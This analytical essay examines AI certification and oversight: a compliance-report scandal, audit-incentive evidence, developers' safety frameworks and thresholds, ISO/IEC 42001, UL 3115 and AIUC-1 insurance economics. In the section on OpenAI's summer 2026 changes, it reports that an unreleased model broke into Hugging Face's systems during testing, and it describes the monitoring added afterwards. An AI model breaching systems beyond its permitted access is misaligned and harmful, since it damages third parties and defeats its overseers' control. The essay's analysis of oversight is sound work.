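Reviewers need to compare reports because a copied report can look good on its own. It will have a plausible system description, sensible tests and a clean result, and a reviewer can see that the results are the same only by checking a second file. Under the guidance, engagements with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests do not meet professional standards. The firm would likely receive a poor review and be ordered to fix its procedures or have an outsider check its completed work.

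The guidance sets out what reviewers should look for and is not a finding about any particular firm. Delve's commercial losses aren't findings either. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that clients including Wispr Flow and Lovable announced moves to competing platforms. In April 2026, Delve and the startup investor Y Combinator "parted ways", according to Delve's chief operating officer, quoted in Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator*. Lovable also holds an AIUC-1 certificate, but the allegations don't concern that certificate.

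WeMoral says that a class action followed the accusations against Delve, but the class action described in Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* (2026) is against Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers and had suffered a breach. Lisa Gill filed it in a federal court in California on 1 April 2026, claiming that Mercor failed to maintain basic security. Captain Compliance, which sells compliance services itself, blames the breach on a "fraudulent compliance startup" and so treats an allegation as a fact. A complaint contains only allegations, and even a win for Gill would not establish that Delve committed fraud.

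### Which remedies have the best evidence?

The full Gujarat package is the best-supported remedy because it made reports more honest and reduced pollution in a randomised experiment. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put its extra cost at around $1,300 per plant and its benefit at around $7,300. A certification scheme that can't adopt the whole package has to choose among its parts, for which the evidence is uneven.

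Repeat checks by a second party have the most support. They were part of the package, and tentative evidence suggests that they also work on their own. When the colleges began re-testing plants that still hired their own auditors, audit firms that had just had a client re-tested filed more accurate reports on other such plants. Fake applications, which took only some invented paperwork, exposed a weakness in Energy Star that the programme's own routine reviews had not. Re-checking also suits software, because a second tester can rerun the same tests on the same version.

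The next step is to remove the client's control over payment. In Gujarat, the pollution levels that auditors reported rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. The timing of the bonus was not randomized, so something else might have caused the rise. Duflo and colleagues also cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which compared ratings of the same companies from two credit rating agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Higher fees are unlikely to help without re-checks, because an auditor could keep the extra money or hand some of it back to the client.

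There is less direct evidence on assigning auditors at random, because the experiment never tested it alone, but the reasoning behind it is strong. If clients can choose their auditors, auditors can still attract business by being lenient, even when someone else pays them. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years at the same plant, yet they falsely passed more than a quarter of readings, so merely making clients change auditors is a poor substitute. One drawback of random assignment is that a new auditor must learn the client's systems from scratch, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complicated fields such as financial auditing. Audits of AI developers would probably need them too.

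The evidence is weakest for publication, and publishing only a list of certified companies can make things worse. Two of the investigators' fake Energy Star firms got enquiries from real companies that had found them on the programme's list of partners. The Delve affair is a single example of what publishing detailed results could do. Hundreds of customers had each received a confidential report that looked reasonable, and the repeated conclusions came to light only when a leak let somebody search all the drafts at once.

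## Who owns the names and texts of AI developers' safety procedures?

AI developers publish their safety frameworks, whereas outsiders could compare Delve's draft reports only because of a leak. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework.

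Each AI developer writes and names its own safety procedure, applies it to its own models and decides when to change it. The name works as an ordinary trademark rather than a certification mark, because a developer may not award a certification mark to its own models.

### How a general term became one company's label

The idea came from outside the big developers. In 2023 ARC Evals, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, was advising several parties on what it called responsible scaling policies. "Scaling" here means building systems more capable than any before. The group renamed itself METR that December. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) credits Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content, and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. It describes a good policy as one that settles five matters:

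- which signs of dangerous capability would make it unsafe to continue;
- which protections the developer needs to contain the risks;
- how it will test for early warning signs;
- whether it is prepared to pause if its protections fall behind;
- how outsiders can tell that it is keeping its word.

One of METR's examples is a model that could guide would-be terrorists through making a biological weapon. Its developer would have to prevent users from getting that help and thieves from taking the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the developer could not prevent the misuse, it should not deploy the model, even inside the company.

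Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its explanation of such policies. "Responsible scaling" was still a general term then. A California state senator had used it in a press release, and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, had used it in a speech. METR warned that different parties might mean different things by the term, but it didn't try to control the phrase and didn't certify anyone who used it.

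Other developers adopted the idea of a responsible scaling policy but not the name. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework dates from 18 December 2023, according to its entry in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. Google DeepMind had its own framework by May 2024, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) covers both of these and Anthropic's. At the AI summit in Seoul that month, sixteen companies promised to test their models for severe risks, and four more later made the same promise. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published frameworks, with titles such as Magic's AGI Readiness Policy and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework. Only Anthropic's title contained the words "responsible scaling", and METR had switched to calling the whole group "frontier AI safety policies".

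An ordinary phrase became associated with Anthropic just because Anthropic used it first and most. A competitor that adopted the phrase later would probably have been advertising Anthropic. Trademark owners usually worry about the reverse, that a brand will become an ordinary word, as "escalator" did.

A developer can own the name of a safety procedure more easily than the method. As with ISO's standards, copyright doesn't stop a competitor from adopting every test and threshold in its own words. METR offers example drafts for companies to work from, which it calls illustrative. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of the frameworks, warns that listing a document is not an endorsement. METR therefore shaped the contents of these policies much as a standards body might, but without a fixed text that anyone could be checked against.

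### Do the frameworks mean the same thing?

METR hoped in 2023 that third parties would compare and criticise the policies, and it has done much of this work itself. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts how many of the twelve policies contain each of nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Accountability measures | 12 |
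| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Set times for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

All twelve companies explain how they can change their policy, but four (Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI) set no conditions for halting development. The count records only whether an element is present, so a company gets credit for accountability if it states an intention to have some oversight, however weak that oversight turns out to be.

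The thresholds are harder to compare because companies use the same words for different levels of danger. The table paraphrases some of their definitions for chemical and biological weapons. Amazon's and Microsoft's definitions also cover nuclear and radiological weapons.

| Company and level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon |
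| Amazon, Critical | Enable a non-expert to reliably produce and use a weapon |
| Microsoft, High | Give real help to someone with a science education making a known weapon, or to an expert making a new one |
| Microsoft, Critical | Make it much easier for a low-skilled person to make a known weapon, or help an expert make a highly dangerous new one |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new weapon, or carry out the whole process without human help |

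Amazon's "Critical" level is roughly equivalent to OpenAI's "High." A model that let an untrained person make a known weapon would be Critical at Microsoft, but at OpenAI it would stay at High unless it could also do the whole job by itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well. A customer who hears that two companies' models are both "below Critical" therefore can't assume that they pose similar risks.

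The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI measures how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021, while Amazon uses publicly available research and existing tools, such as internet search, for comparison. If Amazon counted competitors' chatbots as existing tools, every release by a competitor would make Amazon's threshold harder to cross.

The thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research are further apart still. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, if automation is a plausible cause. A threefold speedup could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but not that OpenAI test. However, the companies use different baselines, and OpenAI's other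 test, a superhuman research agent, might be met sooner.

xAI uses numbers. It will release a model only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. That would be easy for an outsider to check, except that xAI built the set of questions for internal use.

Companies can also change their own risk scales. OpenAI's first framework had four levels, from Low to Critical, and the second kept only High and Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, concedes that the lower two levels had little practical effect, since any decent model would be at least Medium, but argues that they helped people think about how close a model was to real danger.

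### The pause that Anthropic took out

Anthropic's original policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model that crossed a capability threshold needed the next level's safeguards. The company detailed ASL-2 and ASL-3 and left most of the higher levels for later. The system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind, according to wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

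On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the policy's most significant update yet. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide measures are more demanding, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

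Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
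- One company might be unable to meet the higher levels. The research organisation RAND had judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

These reasons rest on the argument that if a careful developer stops and the others don't, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

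Anthropic could have kept the old promise and quietly defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet. It says it considered this but decided that doing so would undermine the policy's purpose. The company deserves some credit for that, because outsiders might not have noticed the weaker definitions.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending Anthropic's change to the policy, notes that the company could always revise it and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post admits that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. A reader on LessWrong replied that Anthropic's employees had never described the policy as conditional on what competitors did, and that the policy's text read as unconditional. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders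 thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now trust no developer's safety commitments.

The defenders are right about the small print. But a promise to pause matters only when a developer has strong reasons not to pause, and those reasons are strongest when competitors are pulling ahead. If the promise lapses in that situation, outsiders should not have given it much weight.

METR's 2023 account allowed for a policy under which a developer could keep scaling if competitors posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including pressing hard for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet, and it changed its own rule in advance, so it has not had to make that disclosure.

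Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that the risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level have strong protections, it will match them or wait until it can. In both cases Anthropic decides whether the condition is met.

Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Besides the changes in version 3.0, some smaller edits loosened it. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the maximum gap between full rounds of testing from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, it stopped requiring them to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. Other edits tightened the policy. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company,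 has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports.

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders have no guaranteed time to object beforehand.

### What one owner is good for

The dispute over version 3.0 also illustrates the best argument for company-specific names, because it was clear whose promise had changed. Anthropic (2026) keeps old versions of the policy online, with marked-up copies showing the changes, so critics could quote the old text against the new one. It's much harder to say who was responsible when a committee of forty companies softens a standard.

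Blame is only part of accountability. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, and senior management can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. Anthropic now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress. One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around Anthropic's weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for doing so through its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this goal as completed in October 2026, nearly three months early. Anthropic set the goal, built the system, designed the comparison and judged the result. The claim may well be true, but independent verification would make it much more useful.

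The next argument is that a developer can change its own safety procedures faster than an ISO committee could agree on a shared standard. OpenAI's changes in the summer of 2026 are an example. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Separately, OpenAI found signs that Astra, an upcoming model, might be Critical for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced new safeguards on 18 August, and the company also said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the new monitoring samples every token (a word or piece of a word) that a model processes and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to computing costs, and OpenAI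 made it compulsory for the trial-and-error stage of training its most capable models.

But OpenAI was not running such monitoring on the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what that model could do. A company that writes its own rules can fix them within weeks, but it can also fail to notice what they leave out. An outside reviewer might have asked why OpenAI was not monitoring its most capable unreleased models.

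In September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, the first to do so. Critical is the top of OpenAI's scale, so the current framework has no higher level for the next model if it is more dangerous.

The last argument for house names is that they make companies compete on safety, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Amodei says that after a few such messages, other companies become much more interested in that practice. This is one executive's account of a strategy that flatters his company, but the mechanism is plausible. It depends on people being able to connect a practice with a firm. Anthropic also says that some competitors have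 copied the kind of filter it built against biological weapons.

Competition seems to have spread the less demanding commitments more widely than the demanding ones. With some effort, a company can publish a framework, protect its model weights and filter dangerous requests, and still release its models on time. Stopping development is a much greater sacrifice, and Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to do so because it did not expect competitors to stop as well. The "race to the top" that Amodei describes was not strong enough to sustain that promise.

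Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026, nine months after that change, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models to let its safety and security work catch up. So a company may hold back without a written rule requiring it to, but it can also resume releases whenever it likes and keep training models during the pause.

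Both companies now want rules that would bind their competitors too. Amodei's essay proposes legislation that would require risk assessment, testing and auditing, among other things. OpenAI has called for shared thresholds that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were adequate, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. As summarized, the proposal leaves open where the first threshold would be and how a developer would pass it, and the developers' own frameworks differ widely on both questions.

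### The law's plainer vocabulary

California and the European Union have begun to supply common terms. California's Senate Bill 53 requires each large developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", whatever the company calls it. The developer must explain, among other things, how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage, through certain causes. These include an AI helping with weapons of mass destruction or carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight.

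Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, so a developer whose model reaches the top tier has to add another. This requirement fills a gap in developers' own frameworks. Anthropic left its upper levels mostly undefined, and in March 2025 it dropped a commitment to write the tests for the next level by the time it had built a model at the current one.

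Neither text specifies where a company must set its thresholds, so OpenAI's High and Amazon's Critical thresholds can stay as they are. But a regulator or journalist can at least look for the same headings in each document, and SB 53 makes a published framework a legal duty rather than a voluntary promise.

Companies have responded by writing second documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for the EU's four risks, while its Preparedness Framework tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Harmful manipulation is a main category only in the Frontier Governance Framework. Anthropic similarly has a Frontier Compliance Framework for legal requirements and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy for the dangers it considers most important.

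This may be sensible, since a policy written around one state's definitions could draw attention away from the worst dangers. It also means that a company can make its boldest promises in the document with the famous name, while its legal obligations attach mainly to the one with the plainer name. The two documents can use the same words differently. In the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as threats to human existence or the collapse of global systems. An AI-enabled attack that killed 60 people would count as a catastrophe under California law, but might not under Anthropic's policy.

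## How do today's AI certificates divide ownership and checking?

OpenAI and Anthropic write their own safety policies, but both are also certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI risks, which neither company controls. CEPA lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and IBM among the other certificate holders. Companies that build products on top of AI models can also choose AIUC-1, which covers AI agents, or UL 3115, which covers products with AI in them. The owners of these two certificates do much more of the work themselves than ISO does.

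| | AIUC-1 | UL 3115 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets the certificate | An AI agent that the vendor picks | A product with AI in it | A company's system for managing AI |
| Who writes the criteria | AIUC, with a consortium | UL Solutions | Expert committees at ISO and IEC |
| Who owns the mark | AIUC | UL Solutions | Each certifier uses its own |
| Who tests or audits | AIUC tests, and an auditor that the vendor picks gathers evidence | UL Solutions | A certification body that the company picks |
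| Who issues the certificate | AIUC | UL Solutions | The certification body |
| Who checks the checkers | AIUC approves the auditors | UL Solutions names no outside body | National accreditation bodies, if the certifier applies |
| Who insures | AIUC sells the policies, and outside insurers pay the claims | Not part of the scheme | Not part of the scheme |

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

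ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in December 2023. A company that follows it must assign responsibility for AI, assess the risks, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond when something goes wrong. Like ISO 9001, it does not set a required level of performance. An auditor can approve how a company decides the number of false answers to tolerate from its chatbot, without judging whether that number is too high.

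AI certificates can be narrow in scope. The one held by the Danish company Auditdata (2026) covers the company's use of AI to support software development, in consulting and in internal processes, and it carries a warning that it "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services". The auditors examined how Auditdata manages its own use of AI, but a customer who hears that the company is certified may assume that somebody tested the AI in its products.

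The certificate also refers to a Statement of Applicability, a separate document listing which of the standard's controls the company applies. The certificate gives only that document's version number and date, so a customer has to ask for the full text. Auditors last visited in April 2026, and the first follow-up is due by April 2027. A company could replace its AI models several times between those visits.

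AWS, Google and Microsoft hold certificates for parts of their AI operations, so a customer has to check that the service they are buying is covered.

At first, certifiers had only ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for auditing any management system. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements specific to AI. According to BSI's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), the standard is meant to help certifiers demonstrate competence, consistency and reliability. *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, from the British accountants' institute ICAEW, says auditors need technical knowledge of AI, auditing skills, and an understanding of ethics, the law and the client's industry. Few people have all of these, so certifiers will probably have to send teams, which makes audits more expensive. CEPA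 expects small vendors to struggle with the cost.

The new standard gives accreditation bodies specific requirements to check certifiers against. In January 2026 the UK's national accreditation body accredited the British Standards Institution (BSI) as the first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 under its scheme. BSI also sells the British edition of ISO/IEC 42001, so it earns money from both the text and the audits. But it doesn't control the text, it has competitors, and its accreditor is independent.

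Accreditation mainly addresses whether an auditor is competent. In Gujarat, licensed auditors who knew how to measure pollution still reported false figures when the factories hired them. Companies seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also choose and pay their certifier. ISO/IEC 42006 does not change that, but it does cover independence, so an accreditor that caught a certifier being lenient would have a rule to cite.

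### UL Solutions writes the test and gives the mark

UL Solutions published UL 3115 on 31 October 2025 as an Outline of Investigation, a set of criteria that the company develops itself for technology that has no established UL standard (UL Solutions, 2025). UL's nonprofit standards body, by contrast, drafts its standards with outside experts. For UL 3115, UL Solutions wrote the requirements, tests products against them and awards the mark.

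The assessments cover robustness, reliability, transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness, safety, security and freedom from bias. UL's older tests mostly checked physical properties, such as whether an appliance overheats. Competent engineers will usually agree on a temperature but may well disagree about whether a product is transparent enough.

The first certificates came on 12 March 2026. One went to an AI agent in an energy management system for data centres, made by Qcells. The agent forecasts power generation, grid conditions and demand, and helps operators coordinate on-site power sources. The other went to Omniconn Platform 4.0, which connects a building's devices and automates tasks such as cooling. UL Solutions (2026) said its assessments had confirmed that the systems were robust, reliable, transparent and accountable, and that safeguards kept them under human oversight.

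These are good products for a new AI certificate to start with, because their owners should notice many of the failures, such as a building overheating or a data centre paying too much for electricity. UL Solutions also knows this kind of equipment well. But it did not say in its announcement how many tests it ran or whether either company had to fix anything, so a buyer has to rely on its name.

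The UL name is a guarantee of sorts, because UL Solutions earns far more from electrical goods than it can yet earn from AI, and a scandal over a careless AI certificate could damage the whole business. In the honesty condition, it has much more future income at stake than a startup does. The drawback is that buyers see the same UL mark on a toaster and on an AI building controller, although UL has over a century of experience with electrical goods and about a year with AI.

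UL Solutions notes that many AI products now learn and improve continuously, partly through wireless updates. The mark relies on products continuing to match the approved sample, but a controller that learns may stop matching it soon after installation. UL Solutions has not explained in either announcement when it will retest a certified product.

UL Solutions also sells advice on using AI responsibly in product development, although UL once prided itself on avoiding such consulting. For certain regulated medical devices, UL Solutions still says it cannot consult for customers whose products it assesses. Its launch announcement mentions no such ban for AI, though the company says it has processes to manage conflicts of interest generally.

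### A standard that changes every quarter

AIUC launched AIUC-1 in July 2025 and revises it every three months. The January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added many controls for voice agents, according to *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide from Mindgard, which sells AI security testing. A later revision added controls for the servers that connect agents to outside tools, after these servers had become common.

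An ISO committee could not move this fast, but the speed creates a problem for buyers. A certificate lasts twelve months, so certificates valid on the same day could rest on four or five different editions. AIUC's quarterly retests help, but Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so he advises buyers to ask for the latest retest as well.

ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, was the first company to earn the AIUC-1 certificate, in February 2026, and had given technical advice on the standard. UiPath also advised on it, and is listed as an early adopter by LRQA, an assurance company running an AIUC-1 pilot. Mindgard lists Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase among the other advisers. Companies that build agents know how they fail, so their advice is useful. But when a company helps to write a standard and is among the first to be certified under it, outsiders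 should want to read the standard, and AIUC-1 is public.

Later holders have had to claim to be first in narrower categories. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in November 2026 BlackLine, which sells accounting software, said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the AIUC-1 certificate.

Even specialists describe the testing differently. Zeltser and Schellman, the first approved auditor, say that AIUC runs the technical tests. Mindgard says the auditor is responsible for running and validating them, and that the standard leaves the details to the auditor and the vendor. Mindgard also says that documents alone cannot satisfy the safety requirements, but Zeltser says they can satisfy some of them. A buyer should ask which safety controls were tested and which the vendor only described.

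Vendors pick their own auditor, as with ISO/IEC 42001, and the choice is growing now that Sensiba, another accounting firm, has provisional approval. Vendors may therefore look for the auditor that asks the fewest questions about their documents. If AIUC does run the technical tests, however, they cannot shop around for easier tests. A scheme with many competing testers would lose this advantage of letting one organisation hold several layers.

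Mindgard adds that AIUC has not published a procedure for handling a certified agent that fails a quarterly test. A company that has promised its customers an AIUC-1 certificate would probably want to know what happens if its agent fails, and an applicant for an EU certification mark would have to describe its sanctions.

In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the accountants' institute AICPA to offer AIUC-1 combined with a SOC 2 report. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as an assurance for AI agents. Peer review may now bring more outside scrutiny to the auditors, but it examines accounting firms, so it is less likely to cover AIUC's own tests.

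### Does insurance keep AIUC honest?

Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC sells insurance that depends on the certificates while also controlling most of the scheme's other layers. According to Zeltser, the security researcher Zack Korman argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC can attract more applicants by keeping the criteria easy. It can also earn more by passing a doubtful agent, because an agent that fails doesn't need a policy.

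The trademark rules on who may own a certification mark would not prevent this, because AIUC sells insurance, not agents. The rules also don't cover investors. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann was an early backer of AIUC, and some certified agents may well run on Anthropic's models. Mann's stake is probably small, but a scheme that advertises independence should disclose such links prominently.

Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings. *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, describes the standard as modelled on SOC 2 and Moody's ratings.

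AIUC's founders reply that insurance separates them from a rating agency, because AIUC suffers too if it certifies a bad agent that causes losses. Kvist told Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". He expects safer agents to get better terms, as cars with airbags do, and he cites UL as a precedent. The comparison with UL is only partly fair, because the fire insurers behind UL paid the claims themselves.

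#### Who pays when an agent fails

Mindgard, citing unnamed media reports, says that AIUC designs insurance policies, prices the risk and sells the cover, but is not a licensed insurer. A licensed insurer issues the policies and pays the claims, while AIUC keeps a commission and may earn an extra one if claims are low. TBPN Digest similarly describes AIUC as working with established insurers.

The table uses illustrative figures to show how such a deal might share losses. In this example, AIUC sells 100 policies at $300,000 each, keeps 20% of the premiums, and gets 20% of any profit left after claims.

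| Claims in the year | AIUC's income | Insurer's result |
|---|---|---|
| $15 million | $7.8 million | $7.2 million profit |
| $20 million | $6.8 million | $3.2 million profit |
| $65 million | $6.0 million | $41 million loss |

AIUC bears a fifth of a modest increase in claims but less than 4% of an extra $50 million, so its share is smallest for the worst disasters.

The same terms can reward AIUC for insuring an agent that it should have failed. Suppose a careless vendor pays the standard $300,000 premium for an agent that is expected to cause $400,000 of claims a year. AIUC earns $60,000 in commission and its share of the profits falls by $32,000, so it is $28,000 better off, plus any certification fee. The insurer is $128,000 worse off. AIUC could avoid this by charging careless vendors more, as Kvist says insurance pricing should, but it has little financial reason to insist on that.

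The founders' better argument is that the insurer can walk away. AIUC would then lose $7.8 million a year in the example, and at a discount factor of 0.9 that future income is worth about $70 million. If the insurer watches its claims closely, the threat of losing this income could therefore discipline AIUC much more than the claims themselves would.

How much AIUC fears this depends on whether it could find another insurer. S&P Global cites a report that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked regulators to let them limit their liability for claims from AI systems. But PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* lists Munich Re and several startups as selling separate AI policies, so some insurers do want the business.

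The argument also covers only the agents that AIUC insures. Mindgard describes the insurance as something companies may buy after certification. If a certified vendor doesn't buy it, AIUC and its insurer pay no claims for a carelessly issued certificate.

#### How large the policies are

AIUC says its policies cover up to $50 million in losses, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. PYMNTS gives a range of $2 million to $50 million for the market. Armilla AI, a rival that also certifies the systems it covers, offers up to $25 million. Testudo, another specialist, offers up to $9.25 million per customer after the insurers Atrium and QBE added their backing.

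These sums would pay for many ordinary failures, such as a chatbot that misquotes a refund policy, but they look small beside the losses AIUC itself warns about. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026), a blog post on the company's latest fundraising, gives the company's premise as a $20 coding agent that can cause $200 million of damage. AIUC's largest policy would pay for a quarter of that. In a real dispute, the solar installer Wolf River Electric is suing Google for at least $110 million over claims in its AI search summaries.

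Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that AIUC's own market report describes a scenario in which a severe event causes direct losses of around $100 billion. The scenario is not a forecast, and critics in the industry note that AIUC profits when companies worry about uninsured AI. But it also weakens the founders' argument. An insurer that has sold a $50 million policy loses $50 million whether the agent causes $50 million of damage or $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond the policy's limit.

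#### Too few claims to learn from

A fire insurer that covers 100,000 similar heaters could spot a bad brand within a year. AIUC issued its first policy, to ElevenLabs, in February 2026, so it has less than a year of experience. Neither Zeltser nor Mindgard reports how many claims there have been.

Suppose AIUC insured 100 agents, and each careful agent averaged one serious claim per 100 years while each careless agent averaged three. If all 100 were careful, AIUC would see two or more claims in about 26% of years. If all were careless, it would see two or fewer in about 42% of years. AIUC could therefore learn little about whether its tests worked from a year with two claims.

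ElevenLabs says that its platform powers over three million voice agents, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. That many agents could generate many small complaints, which AIUC could learn from if ElevenLabs passed them on. But agents that share a model can also all fail at once, and Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, a co-author of AIUC's report, warned of "aggregated, systemic, correlated" losses. Several years without a large failure may therefore show only that a shared fault has not appeared yet.

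Many claims will also go to other insurers. The AIUC report estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may come from conventional policies not designed for them. In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already had AI-related losses. A customer's cyber insurer might therefore pay for a loss caused by an AIUC-certified agent, and AIUC might never see the details.

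Even that insurer may not recognise an agent's mistake as a cyber claim. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that traditional policies are written for security events such as break-ins. An agent, however, can do damage using access its owner deliberately gave it. People could argue for years over which policy should pay, and in the meantime the loss might not appear in any statistics on AI.

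AI insurers could pool their claims records, much as fire insurers pooled money to fund UL, and compare claims for certified and uncertified agents. This would test AIUC's reply much better than AIUC's own accounts can, and would also help in judging the other certificates.

#### Making insurance compulsory

In the leading proposals for private oversight of the largest AI developers, governments would license verification bodies, and the developers would typically choose and pay them. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers would have their own money at stake when they assess risk.

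Developers would still choose and pay their insurer, but an insurer that was too lenient would have to pay the resulting claims. This makes the proposal stronger than AIUC's current arrangement, in which cover is optional and the company that assesses the agent passes most of the risk to another company. A compulsory policy would still need a limit on payouts, and an insurer can go bankrupt. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers more than $40 billion, many restricted terrorism cover until governments stepped in to share the risk. An AI disaster could similarly drive insurers out of the market, ending their oversight when it was most needed.

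### More marks, and a proposal for another

Other organisations offer their own marks. Nemko, a Norwegian testing company, has an AI Trust Mark. IEEE, the engineers' association behind the Wi-Fi specifications, has a certification called CertifAIEd. The Swiss Digital Initiative developed the Digital Trust Label for digital services. In the model of Harbaugh and colleagues, several labels that buyers can't tell apart are worth little more than the one that is easiest to earn. These marks cover different things, but buyers have to read the documents to learn how they differ.

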